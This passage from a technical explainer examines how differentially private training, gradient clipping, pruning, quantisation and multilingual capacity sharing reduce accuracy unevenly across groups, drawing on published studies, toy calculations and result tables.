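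Applying the weights after clipping would preserve their effect. But an example with a weight of 5 could then contribute 5 to the total instead of 1, and hiding its contribution would require five times as much noise in every step, for both groups. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) includes this scheme as a baseline, with noise proportional to the largest weight.

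Sampling a group more often also weakens privacy. DP-SGD protects people partly by leaving each of them out of most batches. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, point out that DP-SGD's usual privacy calculation isn't valid for oversampled or overweighted examples.

Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, use an earlier result to show how strict the resulting limit can be. If training takes very many steps and the privacy budget is fixed, drawing examples at a rate q allows a clipping bound of at most C₁/q, where C₁ is the bound for using every example in every step. A group of n people supplies about q · n examples per step, so its largest possible contribution is

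q · n · C₁/q = n · C₁.

The sampling rate cancels out of this limit, so 100 people can push the model at most a ninth as hard as 900 people can, however often training draws their examples. Fortunately, a large group that the model already fits well pushes much less hard than its limit.

### The missing eights

The best-known early demonstration that private training can harm a small group came from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 images of each other digit. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. With private training at ε = 6.2, accuracy fell to 77% for the eights and 98% for the twos.

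Clipping without noise gave 93% on the eights, and so did noise without clipping, so most of the damage came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained between two and three eights on average. With C = 1, the eights could contribute at most about 2.3 to the total gradient, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. The roughly 28 twos in the batch could contribute up to 28.

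Without clipping or noise, the norm of the eights' average gradient was 12 early in training, compared with less than 3 for the other digits. It fell below 1 after ten epochs. With both clipping and noise, it reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs, when clipping was cutting that norm by at least 99%. The model fitted the eights badly, which made their gradients large. Clipping then kept the model from learning to fit them better, and training for longer didn't close the gap.

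The researchers also trained a model to predict gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and another to judge the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced both models' accuracy more for the smaller group. Group size did not fully explain the effect, since a model that sorted photographs of animals and plants did well on the relatively small class of reptiles with or without private training.

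The size of the harm depends heavily on the training settings. When Xu and colleagues repeated the digit experiment at a similar level of privacy, accuracy on the eights fell from 93% to 25%. In all versions of this experiment, the small group is also a rare label, so some of the accuracy may be lost because the model hardly ever predicts "8".

### When the larger group loses more

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's main examples suggest that private training mostly harms small groups. Xu and colleagues found two datasets in which it did not. The task was to predict income from census records, and the table gives accuracy in percent:

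| Dataset | Group | People | Ordinary training | Private training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 68.7 | −7.4 |
| Adult | Women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 88.4 | −2.8 |
| Dutch census | Men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 64.8 | −15.3 |
| Dutch census | Women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 72.8 | −4.7 |

The Dutch data had almost equal numbers of men and women, but private training reduced accuracy more than three times as much for men, even though the ordinary model had been better for them. Group-balanced weights would have been about 1 for everyone. In Adult, men also lost more accuracy, and there were twice as many men as women. Group-balanced weights would have been 0.74 for men and 1.54 for women, which would have reduced the weight of the group that private training harmed more.

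In both datasets, the men's average gradient was much larger than the women's during private training. This doesn't prove that large gradients caused the loss, because a model that fits a group badly also produces large gradients for it.

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, separated the effects mathematically. They approximated a group's expected loss after one private step as the loss after an ordinary step plus two further terms:

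clipping: η · g_a · (g − ḡ) + a usually much smaller term in η²

noise: (η²/2) · Tr(H_a) · C²σ².

Here η is the step size and g_a is the average gradient of group a before clipping. The average gradient of the whole dataset is g before clipping and ḡ after. The clipping term measures how much the part of the gradient that clipping removed would have reduced the group's loss. Tr(H_a), the trace of the group's Hessian matrix, measures the total curvature of its loss. When this curvature is large, a small random change in the parameters raises the loss a lot.

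At θ = −0.8 in the toy problem, the overall gradient is zero, so ordinary training would leave θ unchanged. Clipping at C = 1 shrinks only B's gradients, so each step raises B's loss by about 0.94η and lowers A's by about 0.10η. The curvature is 2 for both groups, so the noise harms them equally.

For a linear classifier, an example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its features, and in real data the groups may differ in both. If two people have the same prediction error but one has feature values twice as large, that person's gradient is also twice as large. Developers usually rescale features to have an average of zero, so large feature values belong to people who are far from average. Clipping large gradients therefore tends to reduce these people's influence.

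Feature size also affects the noise term, because curvature grows with the square of feature size. Curvature also depends on how close examples are to the boundary between the labels. With two labels, it is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of them. This is 0.5 at p = 50%, 0.18 at p = 90% and 0.02 at p = 99%. A group with many borderline cases is therefore more sensitive to noise, whatever its size.

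Tran and colleagues tested whether relative group size mattered by removing examples from three tabular datasets to vary the ratio between the groups, then training a small neural network privately on each version. The changes had no noticeable effect on the groups' gradient norms or on the extra loss due to privacy. Accuracy did depend on the number of eights in the digit experiments, but this may be because the small group there was a whole category that the model had to learn from its own images. In tabular data, both groups may share most of the relevant patterns, so removing members of one group removes little information.

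The theory of which group loses more from clipping is less complete. Tran and colleagues prove that group a loses more than group b if

‖g_a‖ · (p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ 2.5C + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + p_b + p_b²/2),

where p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the data. The proof assumes a convex, smooth loss and small steps. For groups of equal size, group a's average gradient has to be more than 4.3 times as large as b's. If a has only 10% of the data, it has to be more than 24 times as large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a group can lose more from clipping without meeting it.

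A smaller bound C clips more gradients but also reduces the noise. In *Privacy at a Price* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the accuracy gap on the Adult data began to grow when ε fell to about 1 with C set to 10, but only when ε fell to about 0.1 with C set to 1. With much more noise, the gap shrank again because the model was close to guessing for everyone, so a small gap in a private model can be a case of levelling down.

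### Changing the clipping bound

Tran and colleagues proposed adding two penalties to the training loss, one for differences between the groups' clipping terms and one for differences in curvature. The penalties reduced the disparity in six of eight datasets but could increase it when they were too strong.

Xu and colleagues instead gave each group its own clipping bound. Their method, DPSGD-F, starts from a base bound C₀ and sets

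C_k = C₀ · (1 + s_k/s),

where s_k is the share of group k's gradients with a norm above C₀ and s is the same share in the whole batch. The method adds noise to these counts to keep them private. Suppose that 90% of B's gradients exceed C₀ but only 10% of A's, which makes 18% overall. B's bound is then 6C₀ and A's is 1.56C₀. The noise has to match the largest bound, so it is six times what a bound of C₀ would need.

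Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that the main problem is that clipping changes the direction of the batch's gradient. Suppose a batch has nine examples from group A, each with a gradient of (0.5, 0), and one from group B with a gradient of (0, 4.5). Their sum is (4.5, 4.5), which points midway between the two groups' directions. Clipping each example's gradient to a length of at most 1 changes the sum to (4.5, 1), which points mostly in A's direction. Larger steps could make up for a sum that was too short, but here they would carry the model further in the wrong direction.

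To compare the two kinds of error, the researchers trained networks without any noise on a set of digits with few eights. When clipping changed only the length of the batch's gradient, accuracy was 99.0% on the twos and 93.5% on the eights. When it changed only the direction, accuracy was 96.8% on the twos and 84.1% on the eights.

Multiplying every gradient by the same factor preserves the direction of their average. Bu and colleagues proposed such a method in 2021 to make private training converge better. It sets a large bound Z, multiplies all gradients with norms up to Z by C/Z, and discards any larger ones. Esipova and colleagues modified it to clip the larger gradients to norm C instead of discarding them, and to adjust Z during training according to a noisy count of the gradients close to or above it.

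They compared the methods on digits and on CelebA, where the model predicted gender and the groups were people with and without glasses. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | CelebA, no glasses | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
| Bound for each group (DPSGD-F) | 89.5 | 59.3 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
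| Same factor for all gradients | 90.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| Same factor, adjusted Z | 92.0 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 84.5 |

Both versions with a common factor did better than DPSGD-F for every group, and neither needs group labels. They are designed only to remove the harm that private training adds, so even a perfect version would leave the 6-point gap between people with and without glasses that ordinary training produced.

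The last method multiplies gradients with norms up to Z by C/Z and clips larger ones to C, which gives the same result as clipping every gradient at Z and then multiplying by C/Z. It is therefore DP-SGD with a larger bound, Z, and a different step size. Part of its advantage may come from the DP-SGD baseline's bound of 1 being too small for these images. The drawback of the larger bound is that the rescaled gradients are smaller relative to the noise.

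### When an adaptive bound collapses

A bound that adjusts itself during training can also shrink until it silences a minority. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, show this with a toy problem much like ours. The model estimates an average from examples of which 60% have the value 0 and 40% have the value 1, so the right answer is 0.4. Each example's gradient is its distance from the current estimate μ. After each step, the bound changes according to

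C ← C · exp(η_C · (share of gradients above C − 0.5)),

where η_C sets the speed of the adjustment. This rule aims to clip half of the gradients.

Once C is below 0.6, the groups' pulls balance when 0.6 · μ = 0.4 · C, which gives μ = 2C/3. The majority's gradients then have a norm of 2C/3, so only the minority's gradients, 40% of the total, are above the bound. Because this is less than half, the rule reduces C, by about 2% per step when η_C = 0.2. As C falls, μ falls with it, the same 40% remain above the bound, and both C and μ approach zero. The model ends up with the majority's value, unaffected by the minority's, because clipping at a tiny bound keeps only the direction of each gradient and so turns the average into a majority vote.

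Zhao and colleagues prevent this with a minimum value for C. By the same arithmetic, a minimum of 0.6 would give the correct estimate of 0.4, while a minimum of 0.3 would give only 0.2, so the developer has to tune the minimum. Aiming to clip less than 40% of the gradients would also work here, but the developer may not know how small the minority is.

Adding the minimum to adaptive clipping raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points on two image datasets. The result was also 5 points better than with a well-tuned fixed bound. One dataset, Fashion-MNIST, has 6,000 training images of each of ten kinds of clothing. Its hardest classes are pullovers, coats and shirts, which look alike. Because the classes are the same size, group-balanced weights would all be 1, so the improvement there came entirely from how training treated large gradients. The fixed bound also did better than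 the adaptive bound without a minimum, which supports the suspicion that tuning explains some of the earlier gains.

### Sampling and clipping together

The methods so far try to make private training as good for each group as ordinary training. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues instead aim for the highest possible worst-group accuracy in private training, as group DRO does in ordinary training. They tested two methods that increase a group's weight when its loss is high, using a noisy estimate of the loss to protect privacy.

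The first multiplies each example's gradient by its weight and then clips it, so clipping can cancel the weight. The second, adaptive sampling and clipping (ASC), uses the weights to decide how many examples of each group to put in a batch. It then calculates a clipping bound for each group from that group's sampling rate, so that every step gives all groups the same privacy guarantee. If a batch of 20 has ten examples from each of our groups A and B, each member of B has a 10% chance of being in it, compared with 1.1% for each member of A. B therefore gets a smaller clipping bound than A. ASC also makes training steps less noisy than reweighting does, just as resampling does in non-private training.

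The researchers tested the methods at ε = 1, which is much stricter than in most of the experiments above. They used digits with 474 eights, and CelebA with the usual four combinations of hair colour and sex, where the model had to predict sex. They also used bank records in which the model had to detect fraud, with groups formed by fraud and age. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the average over groups in brackets:

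| Method | Digits | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4 (84.8) | 16.7 (67.8) | 0.9 (50.0) |
| Bound for each group (DPSGD-F) | 5.5 (81.6) | 8.8 (50.9) | 3.8 (49.5) |
| Reweighting before clipping | 62.8 (74.7) | 28.3 (72.5) | 44.9 (56.2) |
| ASC | 75.2 (86.3) | 64.4 (75.9) | 46.3 (57.8) |

Reweighting helped on all three datasets, so clipping did not cancel it completely. On the bank records it did almost as well as ASC, and the difference was within the variation between runs. On the digits it achieved about three-quarters of ASC's improvement over DP-SGD, but it lowered the average by 10 points. On CelebA it achieved only a quarter of the improvement, and its worst-group accuracy of 28.3% was far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The experiment doesn't show how much of this shortfall comes from clipping and how much from the noisier steps.

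DPSGD-F did worse than plain DP-SGD on digits and CelebA, although it had done much better in Esipova and colleagues' tests, which allowed ε = 5.9 on digits and 2.5 on CelebA. DPSGD-F's largest bound determines the noise for everyone, which could explain why it fails when privacy is strict. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also found that its results on digits improved considerably once ε rose above 1.

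ASC's privacy guarantee covers a person's features and label but not which group the person belongs to. This would be a serious gap if the groups were defined by something people want to keep secret, such as a diagnosis.

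## Models with too little capacity for every group

Sometimes a model can't fit two groups at once, however much data it learns from. Suppose a medical test gives scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Everyone in group A with a score above 0.4 has the disease, and so does everyone in group B with a score above 0.6. The model can use only one threshold t, and it flags everyone above it.

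If t is between 0.4 and 0.6, the model misses the sick people in A whose scores are between 0.4 and t, and wrongly flags the healthy people in B whose scores are between t and 0.6. The error rates are t − 0.4 in A and 0.6 − t in B, so they add up to 20 percentage points. If t is outside this range, the sum is larger.

Weights only decide which group bears these errors. If A has a share a of the total weight, the weighted error is

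a · (t − 0.4) + (1 − a) · (0.6 − t).

This is a straight line in t, so its lowest point is at one end. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, the best threshold is 0.4, and all the errors are in B. If B has even slightly more than half the weight, the best threshold is 0.6, and all the errors are in A. With group-balanced weights, all the thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 tie exactly, so chance differences in the training sample determine which one is chosen.

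Training usually minimises a smooth loss instead of counting errors, and the threshold then moves gradually. A logistic regression with the score as its only input matches its average prediction to the weighted share of positives, which puts its threshold almost exactly at 0.6 − 0.2a:

| A's share of the weight | Threshold with fewest weighted errors | Errors in A and B | Threshold of logistic regression | Errors in A and B |
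|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0%, 20% | 0.42 | 2%, 18% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0%, 20% | 0.48 | 8%, 12% |
| 50% | anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60 | any split | 0.50 | 10%, 10% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 20%, 0% | 0.52 | 12%, 8% |

Balancing splits the error evenly between the groups here, which may well be fairer, but the total is still 20 points. A model that also knows each person's group can subtract 0.2 from the scores in B and use a threshold of 0.4 for everyone. This adds one parameter and removes every error. Extra parameters would not help without an input that distinguishes the groups, because a person with a score of 0.5 is sick in A but healthy in B.

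Large networks usually have enough capacity for every group, and overparameterised ones have so much that the effect of the weights fades during training. But developers often shrink a trained network so that it can run on a phone or cost less to use, and they often use one network for a great many groups. Either practice can leave the network with too little capacity for all of them.

### What pruning does to each group

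Pruning deletes parameters from a trained network by setting them to zero. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, deletes those with the smallest absolute values. Sparsity is the share of parameters deleted.

Overall accuracy can hide how unevenly a loss of capacity affects different groups. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues pruned networks trained on a yes-or-no CelebA task. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but error rose by between 8% and 49% in relative terms, depending on the subgroup.

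Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a bound on how much each group can lose. Let θ be the parameters before pruning and θ′ the parameters after it, with zeros for the deleted ones. The rise in group a's average loss is at most

‖g_a‖ · ‖θ′ − θ‖ + ½ · λ(H_a) · ‖θ′ − θ‖² + a remainder of third order.

Here g_a is the group's average gradient, and λ(H_a) is the maximum curvature of the group's loss. The distance ‖θ′ − θ‖ measures how much pruning removed and is the same for every group. A group therefore risks a larger loss if its gradient or curvature is large.

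The bound assumes that pruning moves the parameters in the worst possible direction for the group. In the first toy problem, where 900 A examples and 100 B examples leave θ at −0.8, deleting the only parameter moves θ to 0. B has a gradient of size 3.6 and a curvature of 2, so the bound on its loss increase is 3.6 × 0.8 + ½ × 2 × 0.8² = 3.52. B's loss instead falls by 2.24, because the deletion moves θ towards B's optimum. A's gradient is only 0.4, but its loss rises by 0.96, which equals its bound.

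Real networks usually lose more accuracy on small groups when pruned. Tran and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to classify ethnicity in UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs, and pruned it to various degrees. White faces made up 42% of the data, Black faces 19%, Asian and Indian faces 15% each, and a category called "Others" 7%. Accuracy on White faces hardly changed with moderate pruning and rose with heavy pruning. "Others" started with much lower accuracy and a larger gradient norm, and its accuracy fell drastically.

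The groups in this experiment are also the labels, as in the private training experiments with few eights. If a pruned network predicts "White" more often when its confidence is low, accuracy rises for White faces and falls for the rest, even if the network has lost the same amount of information about every group.

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, found a similar pattern for rare diseases in two large chest X-ray collections. They trained 30 networks on each collection and pruned each network to 19 levels of sparsity. Average performance did not fall significantly until 60% or 65% of the parameters had been removed. Rarer diseases tended to lose a fifth of their average precision earlier in pruning (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.93 in the two collections).

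At 95% sparsity, average precision also fell by a larger fraction for rare diseases, but the metric itself may explain some of that. Random guessing has an average precision equal to the disease's prevalence, so the score has less room to drop for a common disease. Performance tended to decline similarly for diseases that often occurred together. Pneumomediastinum (air in the centre of the chest) is much rarer than emphysema, but the two often appear in the same patient, and pruning affected performance on them more similarly than expected from their frequencies.

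### What balancing can equalise

Balancing can remove one of the causes in the bound. At a minimum of the weighted training loss, the average gradient is zero. If two groups have total weights W_A and W_B, then

W_A · g_A + W_B · g_B = 0, so ‖g_B‖ / ‖g_A‖ = W_A / W_B.

This is why B's average gradient was nine times as large as A's in the toy problem. When the groups have equal total weights, their average gradients have the same norm. Tran and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that the smaller of two groups has the larger gradient in an unweighted model.

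The curvatures can still differ when the two groups' average gradients have equal norms. In the earlier example, the outcome is −x in A and +x in B, each group has 500 members, and the variance of x is 4 in A and 1 in B. Training settles at θ = −0.6, where both average gradients have a norm of 3.2, but the curvature is 8 for A and 2 for B. Deleting θ raises A's loss from 0.64 to 4 and lowers B's from 2.56 to 1.

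In classifiers, the loss for a group with many members near the decision boundary tends to have high curvature, which also makes the group sensitive to the noise added in private training. Pruning can harm such a group even when its weight and gradient match those of the other group.

With three or more groups, equal weights don't guarantee gradients of equal size. Suppose three groups of equal size have the values −1, −1 and +1 under squared loss. The best θ is −1/3, and the gradients are 1.33, 1.33 and −2.67. They sum to zero, but the third is twice as large as each of the others. UTKFace has five groups, so the two-group argument doesn't strictly apply to it. An L2 penalty also prevents exact cancellation, and in a network that fits every example, the gradients are all close to zero with or without balancing.

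Balancing might also help when a model is pruned. Lin, Kim and Joo (2022), in *FairGRAPE*, suggest that pruning tends to delete parameters that matter only for an under-represented group. Suppose one parameter matters only for A and another only for B, the best value of each is 1, and training adds an L2 penalty of λ times the sum of their squares. Under squared loss, a parameter whose group has a share s of the total weight settles at s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.1 and our usual groups (90% A, 10% B), A's parameter is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, so magnitude pruning deletes B's first. Group-balanced weights would make both 0.83.

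### Experiments on pruning and balance

No published experiment seems to compare what each group loses when networks trained with and without group-balanced weights are pruned in the same way. The closest is Tran and colleagues' test of a method that requires every group's average loss to equal the overall average. In effect, the method keeps adding weight to groups with high losses, so it goes further than balancing by size.

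They applied this requirement before pruning, after pruning or both. It usually narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. It often worked better after pruning than before, especially at high sparsity. This makes sense because the pruned network has a new loss minimum and new gradients.

The gap sometimes shrank without any group gaining. In one test with age groups, a small network pruned to 90% sparsity had a gap of 13.4 points and an overall accuracy of 55.9%. Retraining it with the requirement cut the gap to 5.0 points but lowered overall accuracy to 47.2%.

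Another way to find out whether balance protects groups is to prune networks trained on data that are already fairly balanced. Lin and colleagues did this with FairFace, in which the largest race category has fewer than twice as many images as the smallest. They pruned networks for two tasks, recognising the annotated race and recognising gender. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after magnitude pruning:

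| Annotated race | Images | Race task, before | Race task, after | Gender task, before | Gender task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,612 | 73.9 | 64.7 | 94.6 | 82.9 |
| Hispanic | 14,990 | 59.6 | 8.6 | 95.9 | 87.2 |
| East Asian | 13,837 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 94.7 | 82.2 |
| Indian | 13,835 | 75.4 | 37.8 | 96.3 | 86.2 |
| Black | 13,789 | 83.2 | 77.9 | 90.5 | 78.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 12,210 | 66.9 | 31.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 |
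| Middle Eastern | 10,425 | 66.2 | 30.0 | 95.6 | 88.3 |

On the race task, accuracy fell by 51 points for Hispanic faces and rose slightly for East Asian faces, although the two groups are almost the same size. Random guessing among seven categories would be right 14% of the time, so the pruned network must have almost stopped predicting "Hispanic". On the gender task, where race is not the label, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points for every group, and the smallest group had the smallest drop.

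Lin and colleagues' method estimates each parameter's importance to each group by squaring the product of the parameter and the group's gradient for it. It then chooses which parameters to keep so that each group's share of the total importance stays about the same. On the race task, it kept accuracy at 47.5% on Hispanic faces and 48.6% on Middle Eastern faces.

Pruning more gradually worked better still. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) deleted the smallest parameters in stages over 15 passes through FairFace, and trained the rest between stages and afterwards. At 99% sparsity, the groups' changes in accuracy differed by at most 4 points, compared with 16 points for Lin and colleagues' method and 52 for their version of magnitude pruning. Group sizes were the same each time, so the pruning procedure must account for most of the difference.

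Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, reached a similar conclusion on CelebA. With gradual pruning and long training, networks at 90% to 95% sparsity were at least as accurate as the originals and showed no significant increase in bias. Their main measure of bias was how much a model exaggerates a link between a trait and a category of people. If 60% of those with a trait are men but 65% of those the model labels as having it are men, the score is 0.05. Bias by this measure grew at sparsities above 95%.

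The score also depended on how many traits the network learned. Before any pruning, the score for "oval face" with respect to gender was about 0.15 in a network trained on that trait alone and 0.04 in one trained on 40 traits together. Training a network on more tasks therefore doesn't always leave less capacity for each group, if the tasks use the same features.

Pruning can change accuracy by different amounts across classes even when each class has the same number of images. CIFAR-100 has equal numbers of images in its 100 classes, yet Hashemizadeh and colleagues found that the classes' changes in test accuracy differed by as much as 26 points at 92.5% sparsity. Much of this could be noise, because each class has only 100 test images. If the original and pruned networks differed on a fifth of them, chance would produce a spread of about 20 points.

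Results on UTKFace suggest that pruning destroys memorised examples first. When groups were defined by both race and gender, the worst-affected group at 92.5% sparsity lost 31 points more accuracy than average on training images, but only 4 points more on test images. A network that has memorised a small group's photographs loses a lot of training accuracy on that group when pruning leaves too little capacity to store them. Test accuracy falls less because memorising those photographs did little to help with new faces.

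Hashemizadeh and colleagues also tried limiting how much more accuracy any group could lose than the average. This cut the 31 points to 2 on the training images but made almost no difference on the test images. They report that every method they tried, including their own, failed to reduce the disparities reliably on new data.

Less capacity can even help the worst-performing group. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) found that pruning generally lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and on a set of US Supreme Court cases, but raised it for most models on CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues' larger networks did worse on minority groups because they could memorise the exceptions to a spurious pattern, and pruning may make those exceptions harder to memorise.

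### Many languages in one model

Language models share capacity on a larger scale, because one model may serve hundreds of languages with very unequal amounts of text. Researchers use the term "curse of multilinguality" for the loss of quality as languages are added.

Developers often use partial balancing, which they call temperature sampling. They draw each language with a probability proportional to its amount of text raised to a power, commonly about 0.3. If one language has a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and another has a million, a power of 0.3 turns the ratio of 1,000 to 1 into 8 to 1, so the small language's share of training rises from 0.1% to 11%. In a run of a billion tokens, training goes through the small language's text about 112 times and leaves out a ninth of the large language's text.

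Repeated text is worth less each time. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted formulas to 774 training runs with models of up to eight billion parameters. If a language has U different tokens and training draws D of them, with D larger than U, they count this as

U · [1 + (1 − e^(−r(D/U − 1)))/r]

tokens of new text, where r measures how fast the benefit fades. If r were 0.1, the 112 readings would be worth only 11 times the original text, and further repetition would add almost nothing. For Hindi and Swahili, the researchers saw diminishing returns of this kind as repetition increased.

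To measure competition for capacity, Longpre and colleagues varied the number of languages K and sampled them all equally. They modelled the loss for one language as

L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens from that language, and the other letters are constants. The second term is the cost of limited capacity. With four times as many languages, it rises by 16% unless the model grows. The third term is the cost of limited data, and it falls slightly because languages help each other.

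By this formula, serving four times as many languages without loss of quality takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% fewer tokens per language. The calculation doesn't account for repetition, so it is too optimistic for languages that don't have that much text.

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, isolated the effect of capacity more directly. A mixture-of-experts model stores several alternative versions of some of its layers, called experts, and uses only one of them for each token, so it can store more without much more computation. The researchers compared models trained on 12 and on 200 languages, with the same number of tokens from each of the original 12. Adding the other languages raised the loss on the original 12 by this much on average:

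| Experts | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary model) | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

An increase of 0.080 means that the model gives the correct next token about 8% less probability on average. With 32 experts, the increase was 83% smaller. Two more random starts with medium-sized models gave reductions of 83% and 66%, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. Among the largest models, those trained on 200 languages did better on the original 12 at first and fell behind only later in training. Sharing patterns across languages seems to help until the model runs short of capacity.

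When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages, they needed 1.92 times the computation to bring the average loss on the original 50 back to its old level. Even then, 32 of the 50 were still worse off. A configuration that left none of them worse off used 2.32 times the computation.

Smaller studies found similar results. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images. Performance on four languages declined as researchers added other languages while keeping the amount of data per language fixed, but a larger model more than made up the loss. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that turn informal spelling into standard spelling. With 12 languages, performance had fallen by 52% when the total amount of text was fixed, and by 40% when the amount of text grew with the number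 of languages.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, dispute that the number of languages is the problem. They trained three-billion-parameter models on 25 to 400 languages, with English always supplying 40 billion of the 100 billion tokens. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to the amount of text available in each, the loss on languages already included stayed stable as they added new ones. With temperature sampling, that loss rose by up to about 0.1.

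Increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400 also raised the loss on English from 2.675 to 2.707 with temperature sampling, even though the English data did not change. With proportional sampling, the loss stayed at 2.678. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise to temperature sampling repeating text from small languages, much of which is of poor quality.

The disagreement with Longpre and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the studies sampled languages differently. Under proportional sampling, the last few hundred languages supply so little text that they barely affect the others, and the model has little chance to learn them. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each new one competed for the model's capacity. When Foroutan and colleagues kept the earlier languages' data fixed while adding new ones, the damage from temperature sampling shrank, so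 part of it had come from giving the earlier languages less text.

### Unequal losses from compressing language models

Compressing a multilingual model can undo some of what it learned about its smaller languages. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pruning half the parameters of Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion, lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili when it had to write its own answers to questions. In *M-Wanda* (2025), the same pruning method clearly worsened Llama models' predictions between 45% and 50% sparsity, most of all for under-represented languages. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, pruned by half, did no better than an unpruned one with three billion.

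Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits, usually changes a model less than deleting half of it, so by the logic of Tran and colleagues' bound it should do less harm to every group. *UniComp* (2026) reports that a quantised Llama model kept 99.9% of its performance on knowledge tests and 90.1% on multilingual tests, while a pruned one kept 83.7% and 68.2%. Languages with little training text did not consistently lose more than others. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra harm outside English for another kind of quantisation, so the larger multilingual loss is not universal.

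Many compression methods run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to decide which parameters matter. This text is often entirely English, and a developer can balance it across languages without retraining the model. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), multilingual calibration gave the best average predictions after quantisation, though the improvement was modest and depended on the method. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested a cruder form of compression that removes whole blocks of layers. With two blocks removed from a Llama model, balancing the calibration languages improved results in Hindi and Marathi but made them much worse in Tamil.
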